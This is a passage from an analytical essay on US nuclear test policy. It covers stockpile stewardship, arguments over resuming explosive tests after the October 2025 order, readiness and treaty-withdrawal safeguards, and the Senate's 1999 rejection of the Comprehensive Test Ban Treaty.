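Defenders of the programme openly said it was meant to keep people employed. According to a programme plan on the Federation of American Scientists website, confidence in the weapons would depend, without testing, on confidence in the people who judged them. Those people were leaving, and the 1994 review counted 29 designers of primaries and secondaries at Livermore, down from 50 five years earlier, and 26 at Los Alamos. In their 1995 study, Drell and colleagues wrote that the programme was intended to attract and retain experienced scientists by providing new data and challenges.

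Tests had also shown which designers were good. "Careers were made and broken" at the test site, George Miller of Livermore told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory's director, Bruce Tarter, said that without tests the question was whether its scientists could "keep from fooling ourselves about how good we are". He thought they could with the new facilities, and had no chance without them. Tarter was asking for those facilities and so had reason to say this, but the problem he described is real, because a scientist can be wrong for a whole career if no decisive experiment checks his predictions.

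The programme was therefore both a concession to the laboratories and a way to keep necessary expertise. How much of it the warheads required remains in dispute. Mello and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative, "curatorship", in which a small staff would inspect the existing warheads and the plants would rebuild parts to the old designs. They estimated that this would save about $2.6 billion a year if the country also reduced its arsenal. They pointed out that engineers can test every component outside the two nuclear stages without an explosion, and that inspections had found almost no reliability problems in secondaries.

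They also doubted that the laboratories needed more computing. By 1999 the laboratories were doing 1,400 times as much weapons-related calculation as in 1992, when they were still designing and testing warheads. Richard Garwin, a member of the 1995 JASON panel, wrote in 1997 that only a portion of the National Ignition Facility's work was directly relevant to stewardship. He thought much of that portion would be less useful for maintaining existing warheads than it would be if the treaty collapsed.

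The W76 refurbishment supports the critics' advice to stay close to the original design, although the loss of the Fogbank process suggests that they underestimated how much skill copying requires. A cheaper programme might well have kept the warheads working, but it is less likely to have satisfied the laboratory directors, whom the Clinton administration needed to vouch for the warheads before the Senate.

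### The forecasts of decline

The treaty's opponents expected stewardship to fail. In 1995 the Heritage Foundation said that the United States could not maintain a reliable stockpile without testing, and that Clinton had therefore committed the country to "unilateral nuclear disarmament". James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary who had advised O'Leary in 1993, was an influential opponent of the treaty in 1999. He made a more careful argument, citing the laboratory directors, that confidence in the stockpile had been falling slowly since 1992. He said stewardship might begin to stop the decline when it matured in about 2010, but nobody could say how far confidence would have fallen by then.

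The JASON reviewers thought the programme should keep the stockpile safe and reliable for the foreseeable future, but admitted in a footnote to the 1994 review that the effects of going ten years without a test were hard to predict.

In the 2000s the complaints were mainly about staff and money. Gates described the brain drain, and Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, warned that tight budgets and the rising cost of environmental and other rules were putting "the fundamental premise of Stockpile Stewardship" at risk. Miller, by then the director of Livermore, said cuts to computing were weakening work on the physics in weapons simulations. The Congressional Research Service also quoted a physicist who advised both laboratories, who called boosting "an essential process in all modern weapons" and said a lack of funds had "crippled" research on it.

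These complaints came while the total budget was growing. The money may have gone to buildings rather than people, and some observers suggested moving a small share of it from construction to hiring. Nevertheless, in March 2009 the head of the NNSA, Thomas D'Agostino, told Congress that the weapons were "safe, secure and reliable" without underground tests.

The predicted collapse in confidence has not happened. Goodman and Mallin, both former officials, report in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* that the laboratory directors have completed their assessment every year since 1996, most recently on 22 September 2025. (Monte Mallin helped negotiate the CTBT.) In *On The Future of Nuclear Testing in America*, Dylan Spaulding (2023) judged that the programme had exceeded original expectations and that scientists now understood the physics far better than when they first designed the weapons. He works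 for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the weapons programme, so his praise carries some weight.

These assessments are still judgments by the people who run the programme, made without explosive tests to check them. A director who reported that stewardship had failed would be admitting his own institution's failure, but he would also have a strong case for more money and perhaps for new tests, so not all his incentives favour reassurance. Thirty years of assessments show that the experts did not lose confidence, as Schlesinger had feared they would, but they are weaker evidence that every warhead would work.

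### Does the United States need to test now?

The officials President Trump chose to oversee the warheads have repeatedly said they see no technical need for explosive nuclear tests. At his 2025 confirmation hearing to lead the NNSA, Williams said he would "not advise" such tests and that the country should rely on its scientific data. Later that year, David Beck, the nominee to run the agency's weapons work, told senators he knew of no technical reason to test, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor.

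The advice did not change after Trump's order of October 2025. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the nuclear forces, saw no need for warhead tests and supported the latest assessment (Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026)). In May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, also said there was no need (Exchange Monitor's *Wright* (2026)). Their statements are more persuasive because these officials had little to gain by contradicting what the president's order appeared to mean.

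According to Goodman and Mallin, Jill Hruby, who led Sandia and then the NNSA, has said that very small tests would provide more information but that stewardship does not need them. Democratic senators wrote to Trump that the laboratory directors had again reported in 2025 that the stockpile did not require explosive tests (Office of Senator Hirono's *Hirono, Colleagues Demand Trump Administration Reverse Course on Nuclear Weapons Testing*).

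The simplest opposing argument is that a country should not rely on a weapon it never tests. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called testing responsible because "you know what you have and make sure it operates properly" (Losey 2025, *Experts*). Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana said that the military tests essentially every other system at full scale.

This argument has some force, but one explosion would show only that one warhead worked. Measuring the reliability of a whole type this way would take many explosions, and even during the Cold War only a handful of tests checked the reliability of weapons in the stockpile. Engineers can also test everything except the nuclear explosion. Williams said his agency does "more than a thousand" non-explosive tests a year, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

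New warhead designs provide a stronger argument for testing. The laboratories are confident in the existing designs partly because they have exploded them, and the more a new design differs from anything they have exploded, the less the old tests can confirm that it will work. The 1995 JASON study assumed that there would be no new designs, but the United States now plans to deploy its first since the 1980s, with newly made pits. Spaulding thinks the success of stewardship has itself emboldened the laboratories to do this.

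Changes in manufacturing raise a similar problem. In 2000 a senior weapons designer at Livermore said that rebuilding major components with modern processes, without being able to test them, "could drive us out of our comfort zone into the red zone". Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China. Opponents of testing also worry about new designs. Mello and colleagues warned in 1999 that weapons with untested innovations would reduce confidence in the stockpile and strengthen the case for resuming tests.

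The laboratories could answer that some changes are safe. By 2000 they had adapted an old bomb to penetrate the ground without a nuclear test, and the 1994 review expressed hope that better experiments might eventually allow simple changes to a primary. How far this applies to the new designs depends on secret details. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the existing warheads do not need tests, but should be less certain about those not yet in service.

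Ageing may eventually force some changes, but it does not seem to be doing so now. In 1999 Mello and colleagues cited estimates that a pit would last at least half a century, and the first W76 warheads will soon be that old. Spaulding and Asplund write in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026) that the NNSA is speeding up production to solve a problem that "elite scientists say doesn't exist". If they are right, the government can avoid much of the uncertainty about new pits by keeping the old ones.

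A president may also want to test for reasons unrelated to whether the warheads work. In May 2026 Williams agreed with Wright on the technical question but said that testing also had "a geopolitical and a political component", and that the decision belonged to the president. DiNanno, of the State Department, had told senators in March that the administration was still considering how to carry out Trump's order. Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* reports that he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions.

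## Keeping the ability to test again, and a way out of the treaty

A senator who votes to ban nuclear tests may still want the country to be able to resume them if a warhead fails or another country cheats. Clinton's package for the CTBT provided for this with its readiness and withdrawal safeguards. The two depend on each other, since a fully staffed test site is of little use unless the country is willing to withdraw, and withdrawing quickly achieves little if preparing a test then takes three years.

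### Atmospheric tests, 1963–93

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs wanted to stay ready for atmospheric tests partly because they doubted that underground ones could show how missiles would stand up to a nearby nuclear explosion. But in 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, told a Senate subcommittee that underground tests since 1963 had given the country "fairly reliable knowledge" of how vulnerable its missiles were during launch and re-entry, according to the Congressional Research Service. The subcommittee was studying a comprehensive ban, so Walske had a reason to praise the tests that such a ban would stop. If he was right, though, the country was paying to stay ready for atmospheric tests that it hardly needed.

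Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests was expensive, and the tests would probably have been unpopular anyway, so President Ford weakened the safeguard in January 1976. He could do this himself because the promise rested on Kennedy's letter. Planning continued for years, and in September 1984 the energy and defense departments drew up a memorandum on supporting this safeguard and on testing outside North America.

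The 1993 spending ban ended the effort. By then, the main purpose of the promise had been gone for most of two decades.

The 1999 amendment required the United States to keep the "basic capability to resume nuclear test activities prohibited by the Treaty". The CTBT prohibits all nuclear tests, including atmospheric ones, so read literally, the Senate was demanding a capability that Congress had forbidden anyone to fund. The senators surely meant underground tests. A drafter can avoid this problem by naming the kind of test.

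### How soon could the United States test underground?

In 1993 Clinton set a goal of being able to test underground within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision, and the Congressional Research Service reported in August 2025 that this was still the goal. A 2022 directive from the Biden administration used the slower figure, 36 months, for a test in which the laboratories would explode a weapon from the existing stockpile with "limited diagnostics", meaning few instruments. This is close to the simplest test that would be useful. It could show roughly whether the weapon worked, but perhaps not why it failed. A test of a new design with a full set of instruments would presumably take longer to prepare.

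The National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2012 that environmental, health and safety rules would delay a return to testing more than technical needs or the work of restoring the site. The 2022 directive assumed that the government would overcome the legal barriers to meeting its deadline.

The president can waive many of these rules by declaring a national emergency. The actual wait therefore depends heavily on how much political trouble a president is willing to accept, and there could be a lot of it in the states near the test site. *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that since 1990 the government has awarded $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 people under a law compensating victims of radiation exposure. CSIS doubts that the country could test underground even within a few months.

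Skills may have become a bigger obstacle in the 14 years since the 2012 finding. An engineer who was 30 at the last American test is now 64. Barry Hannah, who oversaw the W76 refurbishment, was already worried in 2009 that the lessons of the test programme were being lost. He said that if the country ever needed to test, it "would probably have to do so in a hurry", and he proposed that crews rehearse every year by preparing a shaft, lowering a dummy device and its instruments, and sealing the hole.

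Also in 2009, a commission set up by Congress urged lawmakers to fund readiness to test within 24 months. But the NNSA has had no separate budget for readiness since fiscal 2010. It relies on scientists and site crews who stay in practice through subcritical experiments and other stewardship work, and it pays for them mainly from its research and engineering budget.

This arrangement makes some sense, because people who regularly put plutonium and instruments underground are better prepared to test than a crew waiting for an order that may never come. But nobody outside the agency can tell how much readiness the money buys. The NNSA requested $4.57 billion for the research and engineering budget for fiscal 2027, up from $3.31 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That budget also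 pays for warhead design, yearly assessments and research on ageing plutonium, so the increase is almost no evidence of whether the country could test sooner.

A checkable readiness safeguard would specify the type of test, the number of months needed to prepare it, and whether that estimate assumes an emergency waiver. Otherwise, two honest officials could give very different estimates because one assumed a waiver and the other did not.

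### Leaving the treaty

The 1963 treaty and the CTBT have nearly the same supreme interests clause. Under both, a country may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. No court or vote of the other members can stop it from withdrawing.

A country leaving the 1963 treaty must give the other members three months' notice but need not explain its decision. To leave the CTBT, it must give six months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and state which events it considers extraordinary.

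The longer notice hardly matters if a test takes two or three years to prepare, since the government could do most of the work before announcing its withdrawal. Having to explain the withdrawal could be a bigger deterrent. A president who wanted to test a repair would have to tell the world, including rivals and allies, six months ahead that an American warhead might not work.

After leaving the CTBT, the United States would still be bound by the 1963 treaty and the Threshold treaties. The "whatever testing might be required" of Clinton's pledge would therefore have to take place underground and stay below 150 kilotons.

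The CTBT's withdrawal rules do not yet apply because the treaty is not in force. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 by passing a law, saying it wanted parity with the United States. Both countries remain signatories. Writing for the Deep Cuts Commission, a research project that promotes arms control, Lynn Rusten (2026) points out in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that signatories still have a legal duty not to act against the treaty's object and purpose. Under the usual rules of treaty law, a signatory can end that duty by making clear that it will not ratify, so the United States has an easier way out today than it would as a full member.

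### When a warhead cannot be certified

The supreme interests clause does not say whether a faulty warhead counts as an extraordinary event. A future president might hesitate to say so, as Pentagon officials feared in 1995. The 1999 amendment settled the point in advance. It declared that confidence in the stockpile was a matter of supreme interest, and that the United States would regard "any events calling that confidence into question" as extraordinary. It then laid down a procedure:

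1. The directors of the weapons laboratories, the commander of the nuclear forces and the Nuclear Weapons Council advise the secretaries of defense and energy. (The council represents the two departments and the Joint Chiefs.)
2. By 31 December each year, the secretaries certify to the president whether the stockpile and "all critical elements thereof" are safe and reliable "to a high degree of confidence". The president sends the certification to Congress within 30 days.
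3. If the secretaries cannot certify this, they take further advice from the same people and recommend whether testing is necessary.
4. If the president determines that testing is necessary to assure safety and reliability, the president must consult the Senate promptly and withdraw from the treaty in order to test.

In steps 2 and 3 the secretaries must also put their reasons in writing, along with their advisers' views and any minority views.

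Clinton's version of 1997 described the same officials but left much more to their discretion.

| | Clinton, 1997 | Senate amendment, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| What the secretaries judge | Any warhead type they consider "critical to our nuclear deterrent" | The whole stockpile and all its critical elements |
| When they report | When they can no longer certify such a type | Every year, by 31 December |
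| Dissenting views | Not mentioned | In writing |
| Whom the president consults | Congress | The Senate |
| What the president does | "Would be prepared to withdraw" | "Shall" withdraw, after determining that tests are necessary |

The 1999 version is better in most respects. Under Clinton's wording, secretaries who wanted to save the treaty could decide that a failing warhead was not critical. A fixed yearly deadline also makes it obvious when officials say nothing, and a laboratory director who disagreed with the secretaries could be sure that the disagreement would be recorded in writing.

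The text still has gaps. The president has to forward the certification to Congress, but the text does not mention forwarding the recommendation that replaces it when certification is not possible. Congress might notice in January that the certification had not arrived, but not learn why. The president also has no deadline for deciding whether to test. Because the president's duty to withdraw depends on the president's own determination, a president who disagreed with the secretaries could stay in the treaty.

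Step 4 also does not require the secretaries to have refused to certify the stockpile. A president could receive a clean certificate, determine that tests were necessary anyway, and leave the treaty. The procedure does far more to stop officials from hiding a problem than to stop a president who is looking for a reason to test.

Two later proposals addressed this second danger. John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs who reviewed the treaty for Clinton after its defeat, suggested in 2001 that the administration and the Senate jointly reconsider its value ten years after ratification and every ten years after that. If they still had grave doubts, the president would be prepared to withdraw. A scheduled review gives doubters a set time to raise their concerns, but it also leads other countries to wonder regularly whether the United States will stay in the treaty.

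In its 2009 report on safeguards, the Congressional Research Service described a stricter arrangement. A president who wanted to withdraw would also have to ask Congress to approve one or more specific tests, which the country could carry out within its readiness period. Congress would vote on the withdrawal and the tests together. This would prevent a president from withdrawing from the treaty as a gesture, but it would also let Congress block a test the president considered urgent.

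### Does readiness support a ban or undermine it?

Supporters of staying ready to test argue that readiness reassures people who fear that a ban is a trap, as it did in 1963, when many senators remembered the Soviet tests of 1961. They also argue that it should discourage cheating, because a country that breaks the ban gains a shorter lead if the United States can soon test too.

The second argument is weak at the current level of readiness. If a country repeated the two-month Soviet test series of 1961 today, it could finish about two years before the first American test in response. The United States might also not need to respond with tests of its own, since it has learned much more from past tests than most of its rivals have.

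Critics of readiness worry that it makes testing too easy for a president who wants to test for political reasons. The worry is plausible, since officials in the first Trump administration discussed a test in 2020 as a way to gain leverage in arms talks with Russia and China. A threat to test gives more leverage if the country can carry it out soon. A former official from that administration later argued that the NNSA should "move to immediate test readiness" to give a president "maximum flexibility".

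Preparations can also alarm other countries, which cannot easily tell whether a new tunnel is for permitted experiments, for readiness or for an imminent test. Rusten recounts that satellite images published in 2023 showed new tunnels, roads and storage buildings at the American, Russian and Chinese sites. All three countries keep programmes for resuming tests. Russia has questioned chemical explosions in Nevada that the Americans said were meant to improve detection. Hannah's yearly rehearsal would probably look even more suspicious in satellite images, because a crew sealing a dummy device in a shaft is doing almost exactly what it would do before a real test. If Congress adopted the idea, it would make sense to announce each rehearsal and invite foreign observers.

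### The order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would "begin immediately". He posted this hours before a meeting with Xi Jinping and shortly after President Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo.

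Trump could have meant full underground explosions, very small ones like those his officials accuse Russia and China of carrying out, or missile tests without nuclear explosions. When CBS asked him about underground detonations, he answered, "I'm saying that we're going to test nuclear weapons like other countries do, yes." Within days the energy secretary said the tests would not be explosive and would consist of weapon system tests and what he called "non-critical" tests.

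The order also went to the wrong department. The Pentagon can fire a missile, but the NNSA, part of the Energy Department, is responsible for nuclear explosions. CSIS pointed out that the NNSA could not have carried one out immediately.

The long time needed to prepare a test probably helped the ban in this case. Trump could issue the order without a test site being ready, so readiness does not seem to have tempted him. But the delay gave officials, Congress and other governments time to argue about what he meant before anybody could act on the order. They would have had much less time if the country had been able to test within weeks.

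The episode provides little evidence that American readiness deters cheating. It failed to deter very small tests if the accusations against Russia and China are true, and there were none to deter if the accusations are false. Readiness may do more to discourage open tests, because a president who expects Russia to follow quickly has less to gain from testing first. Putin told his officials to submit proposals on possible first steps towards preparing for tests, and his spokesman said that Russia would keep its moratorium but would match an American test.

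It also shows that a statement alone can alarm a rival. Putin reacted to a social media post before any visible work had begun in Nevada. Nearly a year later, Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's Foreign Ministry, was still calling Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. China said it would keep to its own moratorium and called on the United States to do the same.

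### The defence bill and Congress

In December, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the annual defence bill would end the moratorium on underground tests. It quoted a clause prohibiting tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date" and reasoned that North Korea's tests would lift the prohibition.

The report seems to have mistaken an old law for a new one. Those words come from the 1992 law, whose condition India's tests met in 1998. The old clause was in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, and by June 2026 members of Congress were trying to amend it in Title 10, so the bill probably just moved it. ExchangeMonitor's *Trump signs NDAA that authorizes $26 billion in NNSA funding* (2025) reports that Trump signed the bill on 18 December. The bill left the president about as free to test as before.

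In a passage accompanying the bill, the armed services committees asked for a briefing on what a full-scale test would cost and how long it would take to prepare. The request suggests that, after more than thirty years of promised readiness, the committees that oversee the programme still lacked this information.

In June 2026 two members of the House tried to limit the president's freedom to order nuclear tests. Vasquez (2026), who represents New mexico, where Los Alamos is, proposed in *Amendment to H.R. 8800* that the United States carry out no underground test unless a law specifically authorised it. Horsford, from Nevada, proposed a milder limit in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would allow an explosive test only if another country tested after the new law took effect or if there was a technical need, and the president would have to notify Congress at least 180 days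 ahead.

Horsford's version would reset the condition that India's 1998 tests met, so old foreign tests would no longer count. Its notice period is almost the same as the CTBT's six months, so Congress could recreate part of the treaty's exit procedure in an ordinary law, without waiting for 67 senators or eight other governments. Its weakness is that a president could claim a "technical need" without the certification procedure that the 1999 amendment would have required.

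### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had reported a nuclear test explosion by any country since Trump's order. Kimball said on 9 October that no state was "openly violating" the treaty, and described an American test as something Trump had only threatened. The underground blast in Nevada on 30 September was a chemical explosion set off for detection research.

The budget does not suggest that a test is close. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) reported that the request for fiscal 2027, published about five months after the order, contained no separate item for nuclear tests. The lack of an item is weaker evidence than it would be for most programmes, because the NNSA has long paid for readiness out of other budgets. CSIS expects that a real return to testing would need a large, rapid investment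 and would take people and money away from building new weapons.

American diplomacy has moved further than the budget. In autumn 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN's yearly resolution supporting the CTBT. The vote was 168 to 1, with three abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour. The American delegation explained that the government was not pursuing ratification. In October 2026 the US mission to the UN said the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

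American officials have been talking privately with China about its arsenal and the alleged 2020 test, whose yield they now estimate at ten tons. CNN reported that the administration had discussed visits to each other's test sites, and that China had proposed visits to laboratories. Chinese officials denied making that proposal. Test site visits would address the worst side effect of staying ready to test, because inspectors could see much more of what a new tunnel was for.

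Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) casts doubt on the promise, noting that their countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

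## Bringing the package to a vote: the Senate's rejection of 1999

By October 1999 President Clinton had most of what had helped Kennedy in 1963. The Joint Chiefs supported the CTBT, the laboratories had a well-funded programme to replace testing, and six safeguards covered the risks the military had named. The treaty still received only 48 of the 67 votes it needed. Even with all 45 Democrats, Clinton needed 22 other senators, and only four voted for the treaty.

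### From Helms's committee to a sudden vote

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and it went to Jesse Helms's Foreign Relations Committee. In January 1998 Helms announced that he would hold no hearings on it until the president submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and amendments to the ABM Treaty. Helms thought the ABM Treaty, a 1972 US–Soviet agreement limiting missile defences, left Americans exposed to attack.

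In the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Daryl Kimball, who then ran a coalition of groups campaigning for the CTBT, explains that the administration waited because it hoped Russia would first ratify START II, an arms reduction treaty. Officials could then send Helms the ABM amendments, and he would release the CTBT. Russia did not ratify START II. In the first half of 1999, Washington was preoccupied with Clinton's impeachment trial, the war over Kosovo and charges of spying at the weapons laboratories.

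On 20 July all 45 Democratic senators called for hearings on the treaty. Helms suggested they write to the president about Kyoto and the ABM Treaty instead. On 8 September Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until its leaders scheduled a debate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

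Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, began quietly collecting votes against the treaty in the spring. James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary, helped him lobby undecided Republicans. Kyl later said that by 14 September, 34 senators had agreed to vote no, which was enough to defeat the treaty. By the end of the month he had 42 votes.

The Democrats did not know this. On 22 September their leaders met Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, and discussed whether Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, might suddenly call a vote. They thought it unlikely and decided to propose a non-binding resolution asking for a vote by the end of March 2000.

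Lott responded by offering a vote within about a week, after ten hours of debate. When the Democrats objected, Helms read out their own demands for quick action and said, "I am not going to let Senators have it both ways" (Congressional Record, *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999). Dorgan answered that hearings would be better but he was willing to vote the next week anyway.

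On 1 October the two sides agreed to begin voting as early as 12 October, after about 14 hours of debate. The leader of each party could offer one amendment. The agreement required unanimous consent, so any senator could have blocked it, and White House staff had advised the Democrats to refuse. Joseph Biden explained that if the treaty was going to die, he wanted the world to know who had killed it. Refusing would probably have meant waiting until at least mid-2001, after the next presidential election. Some Democrats also thought the defeat of a popular treaty would help them in that election.

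### The case for and against at the hearings

The Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings, starting on 5 October with a closed session for experts from the laboratories and the CIA. After the closed session, the committee's chairman, John Warner of Virginia, reported that the intelligence agencies had decided they needed a new estimate of how well they could monitor a ban (Congressional Record, 6 October 1999). The estimate would not be ready until the end of the year at the earliest, so senators would have to vote without it.

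On the second day, Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, urged the Senate to ratify the treaty with the six safeguards. They stressed the withdrawal safeguard and argued that tests small enough to escape detection would not matter militarily. By Warner's account, they also acknowledged that it might take ten years or more to learn whether stockpile stewardship could replace testing. Warner opposed the treaty, but the laboratory directors gave similar estimates the next day.

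Opponents doubted that Cohen and Shelton could speak freely, because they worked for Clinton. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who supported the treaty, asked Shelton about this privately. According to Specter's account in the Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October, Shelton answered that the views he had given were his honest ones and that he could always retire rather than state views he did not hold.

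Cohen's position was more awkward because, as a Republican senator, he had opposed a halt to testing on the grounds that most American weapons lacked important safety features. He now said that safer weapons had replaced them. Kyl replied that only one of the nine warhead types in the stockpile had all six available safety features, and that engineers could not add the missing features to the others without tests. Kimball points out that when Clinton extended the test moratorium, the Pentagon had looked at several such improvements and decided they were not worth the cost.

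Schlesinger testified that afternoon about declining confidence in the warheads, and particularly objected to a permanent ban. Five other Republican defense secretaries joined him in a letter to the Senate's leaders: Frank Carlucci, Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney, Caspar Weinberger and Melvin Laird.

The former secretaries' letter described how confidence in a warhead would gradually decline. Its radioactive material decays and changes the materials around it. Replacement parts differ from the old ones because some suppliers have closed and environmental rules have banned some of the original chemicals. After thirty years without tests, nobody judging those parts would ever have designed or tested a weapon. Without a nuclear test, nobody could confirm that a repair had worked. The former secretaries recalled that the Navy had entered the Second World War with torpedoes it had not tested properly,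 and had needed almost two years to fix them.

The letter also claimed that about a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems after entering service. In response, Kimball cites a 1996 study in which the three laboratories counted about 830 defects found in stockpile weapons from 1958 to 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed less than 1 percent of them. All but one of the tests that revealed defects involved weapons that entered the stockpile before 1970 and had since left it.

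Both figures may be right. The letter's figure is a count of designs and includes tests that confirmed a repair, while the study's is a count of individual defects, based on how engineers found them. Eight serious faults would be less than 1 percent of 830 but could affect several designs. The study shows that inspection finds most faults and that the worst problems were in old weapons. It does not resolve the former secretaries' point about how to check a repair, and more money could not fully resolve it either.

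### One transcript, two readings

The directors of the three weapons laboratories, John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Livermore and Paul Robinson of Sandia, testified to the committee on 7 October. They said that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the stewardship programme would succeed.

Warner asked them when it would be ready. Browne said between 2005 and 2010, and Tarter agreed. Robinson guessed it would take 10 to 20 years.

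Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who supported the treaty, asked the laboratory directors whether they would accept stewardship as a substitute for testing if they could rely on the safeguards. Robinson said he would accept it as a substitute for the tests used to certify warheads. Tarter said he could testify only about the stewardship programme and judging the treaty was the senators' job. Levin asked again, this time including the right to withdraw from the treaty, and Tarter said yes. Browne also said yes, provided that the laboratories received steady funding and the country could withdraw.

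The next day, 8 October, senators argued over what the directors had meant (Congressional Record, 1999). Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, cited a New York Times headline saying that experts thought the ban could impair the safety of nuclear arms. He added that the directors were government employees and had given their support only after "a good deal of insistence". Biden replied that he trusted the transcript more than headline writers, and read out the answers to Levin from pages 59 and 60. Warner read out the answers about dates from page 50. Biden said one had to read to the end, and Warner said that the transcript was 117 pages long and that he had sat through all of it.

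In a joint statement released by the Energy Department that day, the directors wrote that there could "never be a guarantee" that the stockpile would remain reliable indefinitely without testing. But they were confident that "a fully supported and sustained" stewardship programme could maintain it, and if they were wrong, the president could withdraw from the treaty and test.

The statement was consistent with what they had told the committee. The two sides differed mainly over the standard of proof. Warner had said that the Senate should not ratify the treaty while there was "a reasonable doubt" that it served the national interest. No scientist could honestly meet that standard for a programme ten years from completion. Biden and Specter asked instead whether the country would be safer with the treaty or without it, and "confident but not certain" was good enough to answer that.

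The directors' incentives may also have made them sound more doubtful. Kimball thinks the laboratories tended to emphasise the difficulty of stewardship to get more money for it. Anyone relying on such witnesses would benefit from agreeing on a written statement with them before the hearing. In 1999 the statement came a day after the hearing, when the testimony had already produced a headline that helped the treaty's opponents.

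### The attempts to postpone

Clinton learned on 5 October, at a dinner with senators from both parties, that the treaty would lose. For the next week he campaigned for it while his allies tried to put off the vote.

Lott would agree to a delay if Clinton asked for one in writing and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton refused to make that promise because he thought it would be hard to explain to American allies and he wanted to be able to return to the treaty if circumstances changed. Specter suggested voting on 15 November 2000, a week after the presidential election, when the treaty could no longer affect the campaign but Clinton would still be in office.

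On 11 October Clinton asked in writing for a delay, but did not promise to hold off on a vote until 2001. The next day Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, promised not to seek a vote before then except in "extraordinary circumstances". Lott tentatively accepted. But the Senate could change its agreement to vote only by unanimous consent, and a small group including Helms, Kyl and James Inhofe of Oklahoma told Lott they would block a delay. Another member of the group, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, complained that a postponement would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty.

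By then 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, had signed a letter asking to put off the decision. They had one more chance to delay it on 13 October, when Lott moved to return to the treaty after the Senate had interrupted the debate for other business. The Democrats needed five Republican votes to defeat the motion, but it passed by 55 votes to 45. According to the Congressional Record, every Democrat opposed it and every Republican supported it, including the four who went on to vote for the treaty.

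### What agreement on the safeguards meant

The resolution of ratification read to the Senate on 8 October contained no safeguards (Congressional Record 1999). Biden complained that the Republicans had kept them out of the 1 October agreement. The Democrats therefore used their one amendment to add the package Clinton had promised four years earlier, now as binding conditions. Helms said he had no problem with the amendment, and the Senate adopted it without objection. The next day, 51 senators voted against the amended resolution.

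The opponents' silence on the safeguards is weak evidence that they supported them, because senators who knew they had the votes to defeat the treaty had no reason to fight over its conditions. But most of the opponents probably did want what the safeguards offered. Even Kyl supported stockpile stewardship, because it would improve the country's knowledge of its weapons.

The stewardship programme and the yearly assessment of the warheads already existed, which weakened the bargain, because a senator who valued them could vote against the treaty and still expect to keep them. Only the withdrawal safeguard made no sense without a treaty, and it was the one that opponents criticised most.

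Warner told Specter that the promise to withdraw was the foundation of the military's support for the treaty, but that acting on it would be dangerous. Countries that had relied on American protection instead of building nuclear weapons might be left exposed once the United States admitted doubts about its warheads, and would need years to build their own. Specter answered that a sudden American test would send the same message if there were no treaty. His point about the message is a good one, but a country outside the treaty could test routinely, without first having to declare that something was wrong.

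Helms listed five problems with a zero-yield ban on 8 October. The safeguards dealt with only some of them.

| Helms's objection | What the safeguards offered | What they left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the warheads will erode | Stewardship, and withdrawal if it fails | Whether stewardship would work, and whether a president would dare withdraw |
| Engineers cannot rebuild warheads with modern technology | Experiments without a nuclear explosion | Final proof that a changed warhead works |
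| The country cannot add new designs | Nothing directly | The whole objection |
| Satellites and other equipment cannot be fully protected against nuclear effects | Nothing directly | The whole objection |
| Nobody can verify a ban on very small tests | Better monitoring and intelligence | Tests too small for any likely detector |

A senator who shared Helms's objections could accept every safeguard and still reject the treaty without contradiction, though the country may not have needed new designs or more effects tests.

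Clinton's advisers had written the safeguards for the Pentagon and the laboratories rather than for senators. According to Kimball, the White House never negotiated with doubtful senators over the safeguards or other conditions. *Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote* (Dannheisser, 1999) quotes one explanation for a delay, that time was needed "to craft the necessary safeguards to get the necessary votes". Whoever gave this explanation evidently thought the existing six safeguards would not be enough.

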